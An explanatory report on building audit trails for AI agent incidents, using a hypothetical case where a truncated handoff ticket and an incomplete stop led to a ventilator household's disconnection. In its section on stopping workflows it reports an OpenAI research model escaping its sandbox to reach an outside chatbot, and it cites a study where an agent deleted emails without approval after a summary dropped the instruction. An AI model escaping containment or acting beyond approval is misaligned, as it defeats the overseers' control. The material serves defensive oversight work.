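A log records only what systems do, so it can't show whether a person understood what they were shown. It might show that a page was open for four minutes, but not whether the employee read the thirtieth line or realised that a "breathing machine" needs power. The employee's next action can be good evidence of understanding. An employee who types "husband on ventilator, cancel the order" has clearly taken in the fact. If the employee types nothing, they may have missed the fact, or read it and then forgotten it.

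The supplier could require staff to select the medical device from a list before closing an H-2 ticket. A selection would suggest that someone had looked for the answer, though a person in a hurry can pick the first item.

### Snapshots of a model's input

For a model, a context snapshot is a copy of the input to one call. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a blog post on incident response, recommends taking it just before the harness calls the model's provider, the only moment when the whole input exists in one place. The snapshot should contain:

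- the system prompt and its version
- every message, in the order in which the model received them
- each retrieved passage, with the version and hash of its source
- each tool result as the model received it, which may be shorter than what the tool returned
- a list of whatever the harness cut or summarised, with the original text or its location.

Successive inputs overlap heavily. If each of 20 calls adds 300 tokens to a conversation, the last input holds 6,000 tokens, but 20 full copies hold 63,000. The supplier can avoid most of this duplication by storing each message or passage once and making each snapshot an ordered list of hashes. If storage is still limited, Darinor suggests hashing everything and keeping full copies only of the parts that are hard to reconstruct, mainly retrieved passages and memory entries.

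The harness has to write the snapshot because no other system has data on where each passage came from and what was left out. A gateway between the harness and the provider can keep a second copy of each request, which Darinor treats as a supplement. The Hearsay results are a reason to give that copy more weight, since comparing it with the snapshot could expose a faulty harness.

Both copies can differ from what the model processed. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Anthropic's interface can summarise a conversation or clear old tool results on Anthropic's servers. If the supplier used that feature, both copies might contain the ventilator sentence even though the model's final input did not. Switching the feature off is safest for cases that could end in disconnection.

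Agents often cite their sources by short labels such as "in-3", so the snapshot also needs a table that links each label to a stored record. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, had two models review 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank. Without the table, one of them, Sonnet, correctly found every earlier record containing the value in question, such as a payee's account number. But in 28 cases only the table could show which of those records the agent had cited, and Sonnet named one anyway in 26 of them.

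Sonnet was right in 22 of those 26 cases, but the evidence it had did not support those answers. Anyone who marked them against the full record would have counted them as correct. Both models did better once they had the table. Even then, a citation shows only which record the agent named, and the agent may have relied on something else.

### When the source changes

The content at a link can change. Suppose the agent retrieved a help page on 3 March that told customers to register medical equipment by post, and the supplier rewrote the page in April. A reviewer who follows the link in May will read advice that the agent never received. A hash of the original page would reveal the change, but the reviewer could not recover the old text from it.

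Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the version number of external data, or storing the data in full if it has no versions. They also recommend keeping a full copy of any memory the agent can write to, since the agent may have altered it after the incident.

Account data change faster than documents. A reviewer who looks up the customer's arrears will see today's balance, so the snapshot has to hold the figure that the tool returned at the time. Permissions change as well. A link that opens for a reviewer with wide access may have led the employee to an error page, so the archive should also log refused requests.

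### What the harness cut

A shortened input can look complete, so the harness should record every cut. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, software replaced it with a summary, and the agent received a scripted message to continue. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

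Without copies of those summaries, a reviewer might conclude that the agent had defied a clear instruction 30 times.

The experiment also shows that a snapshot only partly explains behaviour. The summary lost the instruction in 75 sessions, but the agent still deleted nothing in 47 of them. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those. When the researchers repeated the instruction immediately after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 out of 100 sessions, so having an instruction in its input does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

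The agent in that experiment ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. In wider tests with several summarising methods, Wang and colleagues found that an average of 17% of such instructions survived. Stronger models lose instructions too. On a long programming task in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the first summary left out about one of the task's three rules on average, and by the tenth about two were missing.

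The researchers also tried saving the full conversation to a file before each summary and telling the agent where to find it. This did not improve the agent's scores, but it produces the copy that a reviewer needs. The agent could open the file but didn't have to, so reviewers would also need a log entry showing that it did.

For each cut, the harness should store the text before and after, the size limit, and the version of the model and prompt that wrote any summary. The harness can also prevent some of the losses. Wang and colleagues built a program that extracts the user's standing instructions and appends them to the summary, and more than 90% of the instructions then remained. The supplier could preserve medical facts in every summary in the same way.

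### What an employee saw

Software builds an employee's page from data and a template. The supplier can usually keep a better record by storing these than by storing a screenshot, which is bulky and hard to search.

| Item | Why reviewers need it |
|---|---|
| The data sent to the page | It sets the limit of what could have appeared |
| The template version | A field that appears today may not have existed in March |
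| Truncation | Text behind a "show more" button reached the computer, but the employee may never have seen it |
| Attachments and links opened, with their versions | An attachment's presence in a ticket does not show that anyone read it |
| When the page was open and in front | It limits how much the employee could have read |

Now and then, the supplier should rebuild a page from these items and check that it matches what staff see.

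Time on the page is limited evidence of what someone read. Most people would take about twenty minutes to read a 6,200-token transcript, so someone who had it open for eight seconds didn't read it all, but they could have scrolled to the end and found the one sentence that mattered. An employee who had it open for forty minutes may have been away from their desk.

Each entry should describe an action in terms a reviewer can interpret, such as "opened the transcript of case 20417" rather than a pair of screen coordinates. Pustozerova and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a click on the "approve" button and a click on a certain region of a web page. The server that holds the transcript should write the entry and name the signed-in account, because security software sometimes follows links to check them and can trigger an opening that no person made.

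Email read receipts are poor evidence of who received what. *What is legal delivery?*, a page from RMail, which sells registered email, says they work only some of the time, are easy to forge and don't show what the message said. RMail's product records the exchange between the two mail servers, which is better evidence of delivery but doesn't show that anyone opened the message.

Records of who received what context can also be used to surveil staff. If managers can see how long each person spent on each ticket, they will be tempted to rank people by it. Employees who know this may open every attachment just so that the log shows it, which will make the log much less useful for a review. Pustozerova and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied in depth how to balance the value of extensive logs against the duty to collect as little personal data as possible.

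Most of what a review needs is in the stored ticket, which shows what the employee received without recording anything the employee did. Records of the employee's actions can probably be limited to one entry for each document opened and each decision made, and only in cases that could end in disconnection. Continuous screen recording would add little. The supplier should tell staff what it records and keep the data out of performance reviews. Staff also benefit from the records, since an employee whose ticket omitted the ventilator can use them to prove it.

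### Evidence of origin, delivery and receipt

If a case passes between organisations, either side may later deny its part. Protection against such denials is called non-repudiation. The international standard *Information security — Non-repudiation — Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2020) lists eight kinds. The six that matter most here appear below, with definitions from the previous edition, *Information technology — Security techniques — Non-repudiation — Part 1* (2009).

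| Evidence of | What it supports | Who normally produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The sender created the message and sent it | The sender |
| Submission | A delivery service accepted the message for transmission | The delivery service |
| Transport | The delivery service delivered the message to the intended recipient | The delivery service |
| Receipt | The recipient received the message | The recipient |
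| Delivery | The recipient received the message and recognised its content | The recipient |
| Knowledge | The recipient took notice of the content | The standard's signature methods do not cover it |

*Information security — Non-repudiation — Part 3* (ISO/IEC, 2020) describes those signature methods and covers only origin, submission, transport and delivery. The evidence includes the message or its hash, so a signed receipt for a shortened ticket would cover only the shortened text and would not help a supplier show that it had passed on the rest. Valid evidence also does not establish that a message is true.

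The terms vary between authors. Onieva, Zhou and Lopez, in *Multi-Party Non-Repudiation*, use "delivery" for evidence from the delivery service, which ISO/IEC calls "transport". A contract that demands "proof of delivery" should specify who must sign the proof and require more than an automatic notice. When a member of a standards mailing list asked how proof of delivery would differ from email's existing receipts, Klyne (1999), in *Proof of delivery/non repudiation*, replied that those receipts were only notifications.

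The sender and recipient each keep the evidence that the other produced. Under ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Non-repudiation — Part 3* (2009), the recipient checks and stores the sender's evidence of origin, because the recipient will need it if the sender denies having sent the message. The recipient produces evidence of receipt for the sender, but as Onieva and colleagues explain, the sender can't be sure that a recipient who has the message will acknowledge it.

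*Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets out Even and Yacobi's 1980 proof that, without a trusted third party, no sequence of messages can guarantee a fair exchange between two parties who distrust each other. Suppose some procedure could guarantee a fair swap of a message for a receipt. It has to end, so there is a round in which the sender first obtains enough to prove receipt. A distrustful recipient will take part in that round only if it already has the message. But then it could have stopped just before that round, keeping the message and leaving the sender without a receipt, so the procedure was not fair.

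Within the supplier, the case system can act as the third party if a different team runs it, since it logs every ticket it accepts whether or not the employee cooperates. If the agent sends cases to an outside contractor, the two companies could use a service they both trust. The service would collect the message from one company and the signed receipt from the other, and pass them on only once it had both.

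### Transfers between agents

When one agent delegates work to another and each keeps its own log, reviewers have to establish that an entry in one log refers to an entry in the other. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder, the receiving agent stores the hash of the parent event from the requesting agent's log.

Suppose a supplier's agent asks a contractor's agent to check a register of medical equipment. The supplier's agent logs the request, and the contractor's agent stores a hash of that log entry with the requester's identity and the scope of the authority it received. If the supplier later added a mention of a ventilator to its entry, the entry's hash would no longer match the one in the contractor's log. For work between organisations, Bindschaedler and colleagues add a signed token so reviewers can check that the requesting side granted the authority.

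This binds the logs in only one direction, because the supplier's log still contains no evidence that the contractor's agent received anything. The agent should send back the hash of its own first log entry for the supplier to store. Until the hash arrives, the supplier should list the request as unacknowledged.

The sender's and receiver's logs may refer to the same event without showing that the text received matches the text sent. The sender should log a hash of the message as sent, and the receiver should log a hash of the message as received. If the receiving agent then summarises the case for a third agent, that transfer needs its own snapshot. Binding also does not help with transfers that nobody recorded, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design's goals.

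### The ticket on 3 March

The conversation in the disconnection case was 6,200 tokens long, and the ticket had room for 2,000. The handoff software cut the end of the conversation to make it fit, which removed the customer's sentence about the ventilator. The form had no field for the reason for the handoff, so nothing else in the ticket mentioned a medical need. The ticket included a link to the full transcript, but the supplier did not log who opened transcripts.

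| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier sent the employee the medical fact in the ticket. | The case system holds the complete ticket, and the fact is not in it. | Contradicted |
| The employee opened the transcript. | There is no log of openings. | Undecidable |
| The employee who decided the case had the customer's statement on screen at the time. | The statement was not in the ticket, but the employee may have read it in the transcript. | Undecidable |

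The claim about the employee's screen is the one the supplier fixed in advance. Splitting that claim in two lets the review report a definite failure, the shortened ticket, which a single verdict of "undecidable" would have hidden.

That failure probably affected other households. The agent issued the handoff three seconds after the customer's statement, so the statement was at the end of the conversation. If other handoffs follow as quickly, cutting from the end will remove the sentence that triggered the handoff from every ticket whose conversation is long enough to be cut. Reviewers should check the other H-2 tickets straight away.

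Cutting from the beginning would have kept the ventilator sentence, but it would lose a medical need that a customer mentioned at the start of a long call. In Wang and colleagues' tests, keeping only the five most recent turns lost all the instructions from users' first messages. A safer ticket would have one required field for the sentence that triggered the handoff and another for the policy, and would show staff how much of the conversation is missing.

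The link shows at most that the transcript was available, and only if the employee's account had permission to open it, though the supplier may argue that the link was enough. Whether someone should have opened the transcript depends on training, workload, and how urgent a ticket looks when it seems to concern ordinary arrears. If the employee says they never opened it, neither they nor the supplier can prove whether that is true. A complete access log for the transcripts over those nineteen hours would have shown whether they did.

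## Recording whether a workflow was stopped

The employee who accepted the ventilator case pressed a stop button less than seven minutes later, yet the household still lost its electricity the next morning. Reviewers could not tell why from an entry that read only "stopped." Stopping a workflow involves several events, often in different systems, and the supplier should record each one. In the table, "workers" are the programs that carry out the workflow's steps.

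| Event | What the entry should contain | Best writer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop requested | Who asked, when and why, and what they meant to stop | The system with the stop button |
| Stop authorised | Who decided, and the rule that gave them the power | Case system or authorisation server |
| Stop sent | Every destination, each with its own entry | Workflow engine |
| Stop received | An acknowledgement from each worker | Workflow engine |
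| Stop taken into effect | What each worker was doing, and whether it finished, dropped or undid it | The worker |
| Last effect seen | The latest change outside the agent, and how long reviewers kept looking for later ones | The system where the effect occurs, such as the mail gateway or the meter |
| Restart | Who restarted the workflow, when, and from which step | Workflow engine |

If the engine sends a stop command to six workers and only five acknowledge it, the sixth may have crashed or may still be sending emails. The engine also needs a list of the workers that were running at the time, or nobody will notice that one didn't respond.

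A long time can pass between a request to stop a workflow and its authorisation. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the case three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. If only the alarm and the end of the run were on record, a reviewer could not tell whether the delay came from deciding to stop the run or from shutting it down.

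The supplier can avoid most of that delay by letting any employee stop a disconnection without approval and requiring approval only for the restart. A single entry can then record both the request and its authorisation.

### Pause, cancel, terminate and revoke

A button labelled "stop" may do any of four things, so its receipt should name which one.

| Kind of stop | What it does | What can keep running |
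|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds back new steps and keeps the workflow's place | Steps already under way, timers, sub-agents and scheduled jobs |
| Cancel | Asks the workflow to finish early and clean up | Any step that has not received the request, or ignores it |
| Terminate | Closes the workflow at once, with no clean-up | Steps already running on workers |
| Revoke | Withdraws a permission that the workflow needs | The workflow's own code, and requests that another system has already accepted |

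None of these recalls an order that has already gone to another firm.

Temporal is a durable workflow engine, which records each step so that a workflow can resume after a crash. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* explains that pausing a workflow does not interrupt steps that are already running, and that the engine does not report when the last of them has finished. Timers also keep running. For example, if a timer is due to release a disconnection order at 08:00 and an employee pauses the workflow the evening before, the timer expires during the pause but the order is not sent. If a colleague then unpauses the workflow at 11:00 for some other reason, the order can go out immediately.

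A cancellation request that arrives while a workflow is paused takes effect only after someone unpauses the workflow. A reviewer who finds both a pause and a cancellation request might think the workflow had already been cancelled when it was only paused.

"Pause" can mean different things in different products. In Hatchet, another workflow engine, pausing a workflow holds all its future runs but lets runs that have already started continue, according to Hatchet's *Pausing Workflows*. Someone who paused a workflow to stop one household's case would have left that case running and held up new cases for other households.

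Temporal's *Cancellation* recommends cancelling in most cases and terminating only workflows that are stuck. Cancelling gives the workflow's code a chance to clean up, for example by withdrawing an order, which termination does not. Termination also doesn't necessarily stop the work sooner. According to an answer in the Temporal user forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server does not notify workers of a termination, so any task they are running continues. A step that was still waiting for a timer never starts.

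### What an engine's history can show

Temporal's event history has separate entries for a cancellation request, a completed cancellation and a termination. The request entry can include the reason and the account that made the request, but only later entries show whether the workflow stopped.

| Entry after the cancellation request | What reviewers can conclude |
|---|---|
| Cancelled | The workflow's code dealt with the request and closed |
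| Completed | The workflow finished successfully despite the request |
| Terminated | Someone closed the workflow by force, without clean-up |
| No closing entry | The workflow is still open, perhaps because it is paused or no worker is available |

An organisation that counted cancellation requests as stops would get the second and fourth cases wrong, and those are the ones where work may have gone ahead.

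The individual steps, which Temporal calls activities, also need checking. A running activity receives a cancellation request only when it next sends the engine a heartbeat, so an activity that sends no heartbeats never receives it. An activity that works through a list of 400 reminder emails without a heartbeat could send all of them after the cancellation was requested.

Even the entry for a completed cancellation can come too early. Temporal's *ActivityCancellationType* lists three settings for what happens when a workflow cancels an activity:

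- send the request and immediately report the activity as cancelled
- report it as cancelled without sending a request at all
- wait until the activity has finished cancelling.

A workflow can close as cancelled while one of its activities is still sending an email, unless the developer set it to wait for the activity. Reviewers therefore need the version of the workflow's code that was running to see which setting applied.

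However a workflow closes, the closing entry is the last one in its history. If an activity is still running at that point, nothing it does afterwards is recorded there, so a history that ends in "cancelled" or "terminated" is not evidence that nothing happened later.

Temporal adds the start of an activity to the workflow's history only once the activity has closed. If someone terminates a workflow while it is sending a disconnection order, the history may show only that Temporal scheduled the step, even if the order was sent. Reviewers could easily conclude that the order was never sent, and only the order system's log could show whether it was.

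Staff can also pause or reset a single activity by hand, and those interventions never appear in the event history. Temporal's *Activity Operations* cautions that a successful response means "the request was accepted, not that the Activity stopped". The engine's display shows who intervened only until the activity completes or the workflow closes. An employee who pauses an activity during an incident should record the pause elsewhere at the time, preferably through a tool that does so automatically.

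A stopped workflow can start again under a new run ID. Resetting a workflow in Temporal terminates the current run and starts another from a chosen point, and retries and schedules can also start new runs. A reviewer who opens only the original run will see that it is closed, even if the workflow is running again. Reviewers should find the whole series of runs, which they can do because each later run stores the first run's ID.

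### OpenAI's 35-second figure

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection around the company's models. If one fails, others can limit the harm or alert staff to intervene. For research work, the company stops models by revoking permission through a central system named Control Room.

Every research job sends its identifier with each request to a model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room before answering. A person or a monitoring system can have Control Room mark the identifier as stopped, and the job's next request then fails (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models*, 2026).

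OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds from a decision to intervene until model output halts. The company's more exact definition, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, starts later, when Control Room receives the instruction, and ends when the job can make no further progress. OpenAI says the delay occurs because the system briefly caches permissions to cope with the number of requests. The company is working to bring the delay down to zero.

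The 35-second figure covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure. Raj notes in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that the company has separate tools for taking down the models it serves to customers. An electricity supplier that runs its agent on an OpenAI model therefore can't assume that a stop will take 35 seconds.

The 35-second figure also leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In the September incident, that took hours, which would have been much longer than any delay in Control Room. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also points out that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. If its code already held a list of emails to send, it could presumably go on sending them. The time to the last effect may therefore be longer than 35 seconds.

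The design is still worth copying. OpenAI put the check where the model runs because researchers write and change their own code all the time, and a faulty experiment might keep running after an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, every request is refused until it recovers. The supplier could put a similar check in the gateway to its order system, which would reject any disconnection order for a case on a stop list. If the list were unavailable, the gateway would reject all disconnection orders. Some customers in arrears would then keep their electricity a little longer, which is a minor drawback.

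### Showing that nothing happened afterwards

A worker's acknowledgement is only the worker's own account. To establish that the effects ceased, reviewers need independent logs from the systems where those effects would appear, complete for the whole period after the stop.

If the supplier revokes the agent's key to the order system, that system should log every later attempt to use it. Refused attempts show that the workflow was still trying to use the key and that the revocation worked. If the log shows no refused attempts, the workflow may have stopped or may have found another key. The supplier should also test the revoked key once with a harmless request and keep a record of the refusal, since some systems cache permissions, as Control Room does, and may still accept a revoked key.

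**Queues.** Suppose 40 orders were waiting when someone pressed stop, and the queue is empty an hour later. The orders could all have been cancelled or disconnected, so reviewers have to account for each one. They might find that staff removed 31, the gateway refused six and three ran. A queue can also fill up during a pause, so whoever approves the restart should check what is waiting. In Hatchet, events can still create new runs of a paused workflow, and those runs wait until they expire or someone unpauses the workflow.

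If sub-agents run as child workflows (workflows started by another workflow), a setting determines what happens to them when the parent ends. According to Temporal's *Parent Close Policy*, the engine terminates the children by default when the parent closes, but a developer can have it send them a cancellation request or leave them running. AWS's *childPolicy* describes the same choices for when a parent is terminated in Amazon's workflow engine. In Amazon's engine, a cancellation request only adds an entry to the child's history, and the child's own logic has to act on it. Reviewers should read each child's history as well as the parent's.

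Pausing a workflow in Temporal leaves schedules running. A nightly job that looks for unpaid accounts could create a new order for the same household under a different case number. Reviewers should search for later orders by account as well as by correlation identifier.

When a workflow has passed work to another service, Temporal separately records that the workflow requested a cancellation, that the request reached the service or failed, and that the work ended as cancelled. Delivery of the request does not mean that the service acted on it. With one setting, Temporal reports the cancellation to the calling workflow immediately, even though the request may never arrive if that workflow closes too soon. A contractor may not keep such detailed records, in which case the supplier needs a reply that gives the order number, the status "cancelled" and the time.

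### Refunds, recalls and reconnections

When a stop comes too late, staff may still be able to reverse an effect. The reversal is a new event and needs its own receipt, linked to the original receipt by event identifier. Nobody should delete or correct the original receipt. If the agent wrongly takes £80 from a customer and the supplier refunds it, the customer's balance looks as if neither event had happened.

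| Effect | Reversal | Evidence that it worked | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment taken in error | Refund | The bank's record that the money reached the customer | Bills that the customer missed in the meantime |
| Email sent to the wrong person | Recall | The mail system's result for each recipient | What a recipient has already read or copied |
| Disconnection | Reconnection | The meter's record that the supply is back on | The hours without electricity |

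The last column is a reason to record the time between the effect and its reversal. A customer refunded after three weeks has the same balance as one refunded within a minute, but may have been unable to pay the rent in the meantime.

A single change by an agent may have to be reversed in several systems. SC Media warns that when an agent changes a database record, automated workflows can carry the change into other systems before anyone detects the incident. If the agent wrongly marks an account as in arrears, correcting the account won't necessarily correct the copy sent to a debt collector. The supplier should list every system that received the change and record the result of the reversal in each.

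A reversal doesn't show that the workflow stopped, either. If it is still running, it may take the same £80 again the next night.

### Measuring a stop

The most useful measures are the time from the stop request to the last effect and the number of effects in that time. The supplier can estimate both before an incident. Suppose four workers each send an email every 5 seconds and check for a stop every 30 seconds. On average, a worker will reach its next check 15 seconds after the request and will have sent about three more emails by then. The four workers together will send about 12 emails on average and about 24 in the worst case. If the mail gateway logs 60, another process is probably sending emails too.

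By the same calculation, checking every 5 seconds would cut the average to about two emails in total, while a faster stop button would make hardly any difference.

The effects of clean-up should be counted separately. A cancelled workflow might send a customer an apology or withdraw an order, and counting those actions as failures to stop would make a design that cleans up look worse than one that doesn't.

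Both measures depend on how long the search for effects lasts. It should continue until every order that was outstanding at the time of the stop has run, expired or been cancelled by the system that holds it. If it ends sooner, a stop that looked perfect can turn out to have failed because a single order ran after a long delay. The count also gives a stray reminder email the same weight as a disconnection, so a report should describe the effects.

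### The stop on 3 March

The employee saw only a billing dispute and pressed stop, which sent the workflow engine a cancellation request.

| Time | Event | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| 13:30:00 | The disconnection order goes to a contractor | Order system |
| 15:47:05 | The employee presses stop | Case system |
| 15:47:06 | The engine logs the request | Workflow engine |
| 15:47:19 | The last worker confirms that it has stopped | Workflow engine |
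| No entry | A cancellation reaches the contractor | Contractor's order log |
| 09:15, 4 March | The contractor's order runs and the electricity goes off | Meter |

The engine stopped, but the disconnection still went ahead. Reviewers can support a narrow claim that the workflow's workers had stopped by 15:47:19, provided the engine's list of workers was complete. The evidence contradicts the claim the supplier fixed in advance, that a stop reached the system holding the order and that this system cancelled it before 09:15. By the afternoon of 3 March the order was in the contractor's system, which received no cancellation, and the order ran.

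The stop took 14 seconds if measured to the last worker's confirmation, but 17 hours, 27 minutes and 55 seconds if measured to the last effect, with one effect in between. If the supplier had checked an hour after the employee pressed the button, it would have counted no effects and might have reported the stop as a success.

The engine worked according to its rules. The step that sent the order had finished more than two hours before the stop, so the engine had no running work to cancel. The order had also gone out 32 minutes before the customer mentioned the ventilator, so even an instant handoff could have prevented the disconnection only if a person or software had then contacted the contractor.

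The supplier could add a clean-up step that runs whenever anyone cancels an arrears workflow. It would send the contractor a cancellation, wait for a reply and alert a person if none came. Terminating the workflow would skip this step, so the employee's button should always cancel it instead.

The message the employee saw after pressing the button also matters. If the screen showed "Stopped", they had no reason to do anything more, particularly for what looked like a billing dispute. A message such as "Workflow stopped, contractor's order still active" would have given them more than seventeen hours to follow up by phone.

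## Making changes show and making records survive a crash

Records need different protections against tampering and crashes. Before a review begins, someone with access to the case system could change the time an employee accepted the ventilator ticket or delete the entry for the stop. A record can also disappear within a second of the event if the computer holding it crashes before saving it.

### Hash chains

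The table shows a hash chain of four records from the case system on 3 March, with invented four-character hashes. The last column is the hash of each record's content together with the previous hash it stores.

| Record | Content | Stored hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:12, ticket created | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 15:40:31, ticket accepted | 7c1e | b402 |
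| 3 | 15:47:05, stop pressed | b402 | 19fa |
| 4 | 15:52:40, ticket created for another household | 19fa | e6d3 |

Suppose a manager wants the wait in the staff queue to look shorter and changes the time in record 2 to 14:10:31. The hash of record 2 is now 5d88, but record 3 still stores the old hash, b402. Reviewers who recompute the chain will find that only the link between records 2 and 3 fails. They will know that something changed there, but not what the original time was.

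Deleting record 2 would also break the chain, because the hash stored in record 3 would not match record 1. Swapping two records would break it too.

The manager could still edit or delete record 4, because no later record stores its hash. As Sahu warns, anyone can cut records from the end and leave a shorter chain that passes every check. Hashing also needs no secret, so a manager who can write to the whole log could change record 2 and recompute every hash after it.

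### Signatures

Digital signatures make it harder to rebuild a chain. The system that writes the log signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, the manager can't produce a valid signature for the altered record. Signatures alone don't reveal a missing record, so the log also needs a chain or signed sequence numbers.

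If an attacker takes over the machine and copies the key, they can rebuild the chain and sign it again. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way to protect the entries written before such a takeover, and recent designs for agent logs still draw on it. An earlier version of the work, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps:

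1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key.
2. The logging machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for the first entry.
3. It replaces the key with a hash of the key, erases the old one, and uses the new key for the next entry.

An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and can't compute the earlier keys from it, so they can't forge codes for the first 500 entries. The trusted machine can compute all the keys from the starting key and check every entry. The attacker can delete old entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion the next time the two machines communicate.

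### Merkle trees

Proving that one event belongs to a long hash chain can require a lot of data. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the example of a log with 80 million events, where such a proof might take 800 MB. The paper's prototype needed 3 KB because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree.

To build a Merkle tree for the four records above, the software hashes each record, which gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It hashes *a* and *b* together to get *g*, and *c* and *d* together to get *h*. It then hashes *g* and *h* together to get the root, which changes if any record changes.

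To prove that record 2 is in the log, the supplier provides the record along with *a* and *h*. The reviewer hashes the record to get *b*, combines it with *a* to get *g*, and combines that with *h* to get the root. If the result matches a root the reviewer already trusts, this exact record is in the log. The reviewer doesn't need to see any other customer's records.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 100,000 records needs at most 17 hashes, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes at most 544 bytes.

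A tree can also show that a log has gained records without any change to the old ones. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) uses essentially the same tree as Crosby and Wallach for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Suppose the case system's log grows from four records to seven. The supplier gives the reviewer one hash that covers the three new records. The reviewer combines it with the old root, and the result matches the new root only if the first four records are unchanged. For other log sizes, the proof may need a few more hashes.

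None of this helps if the reviewer gets the trusted root from the person who altered the log, because anyone who controls the whole log can build a new tree as easily as a new chain.

### Checkpoints held by another party

A checkpoint is a hash of the log so far, such as the latest Merkle root, that another party holds. Suppose the supplier sends an auditor a checkpoint at 16:00 on 3 March. If anyone later changes the four records above, the log will no longer match the auditor's checkpoint, even if the manager has the signing key. Records written after 16:00 are not protected in this way until the next checkpoint. A checkpoint should also include the number of records, so that reviewers can tell if someone has cut the log short.

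A dishonest supplier could keep two versions of its log, each internally consistent, and show one to its auditor and the other to the customer's lawyer. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent this, so users have to trust whoever runs the log. The auditor and the lawyer could catch the supplier by comparing checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors routinely exchange them, or that the log's operator publish each one where everybody will see the same copy.

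Another approach is to have several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a system for recording agent runs, does this and also gets a signed timestamp from an outside service. The timestamp shows that the records existed by a certain time, but the times inside them could still be wrong.

The supplier gains little if its own logging team holds the checkpoints. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log within the same trust domain still requires trust in its operator.

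Schneier and Kelsey offer an alternative that needs few resources, in which two machines exchange their latest chain hashes and each records the other's hash in its own log. The supplier and its disconnection contractor could do this every evening. Anyone who later rewrote the supplier's log for 3 March would also have to change the contractor's log.

Someone also has to run the checks. If nobody examines the log, as Crosby and Wallach point out, nobody will detect tampering.

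### Write-once storage

Cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Schneier and Kelsey's answer in the 1990s was a paper printout or a disk that a computer could write to only once. Cloud providers now offer a software version. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes:

- In compliance mode, no user can overwrite or delete a stored record until its retention period ends, and nobody can shorten the period. The only way round this is to delete the whole AWS account.
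- In governance mode, users with a special permission can remove the lock. The web console sends the override automatically if the user has that permission, so an administrator could delete a record without realising that it was locked.

Compliance mode is the better choice for evidence, provided that nobody who runs the agent can close the account. A record can still appear deleted, because an ordinary delete request succeeds but only places a marker on top of the locked version. Someone can also store a new version under the same name. Reviewers should therefore ask for every version of a record, with its arrival time.

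The table compares the protections. It assumes that the forger doesn't have the signing key and hasn't rebuilt the chain.

| Protection | Edited record | Deleted record | Reordered records | Two versions shown to two parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Exposed, except in the last record | Exposed, except at the end | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Signature on each record | Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed, but both versions carry the signer's signature |
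| Merkle tree with a trusted root | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Checkpoint held by another party | Exposed up to the checkpoint | Exposed up to the checkpoint | Exposed up to the checkpoint | Exposed if the parties compare checkpoints |
| Write-once storage | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Not exposed |

### When an attacker controls the machine

These protections apply only to what the log already contains. Schneier and Kelsey write that once an attacker controls the logging machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants. Someone who took over the case system at 15:00 could invent an acceptance at 15:40 with a valid signature and a correct place in the chain.

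Reviewers who discover that an attacker took over a machine need to establish when the takeover began. They should treat everything the machine wrote afterwards as unreliable, even if it passes every check. The attacker may also have rewritten records made between the last checkpoint and the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey suggest setting the interval between checkpoints according to the risk. If a machine might be compromised once a minute, it should send its entries elsewhere at least that often.

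**Who holds the key.** An insider with the signing key can do as much damage as an attacker. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that anyone holding NovaFabric's key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it. The supplier should therefore keep its gateway's key away from the agent, the harness and the team that runs them. A hardware security module, which signs data without releasing the key, would prevent copying, but someone who controls the gateway could still use the module to sign a false record.

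Requiring two keys for an important change protects less than it seems to, because one person may hold both. The supplier should assign each key to a named person or system and log every time a key is used outside the normal process.

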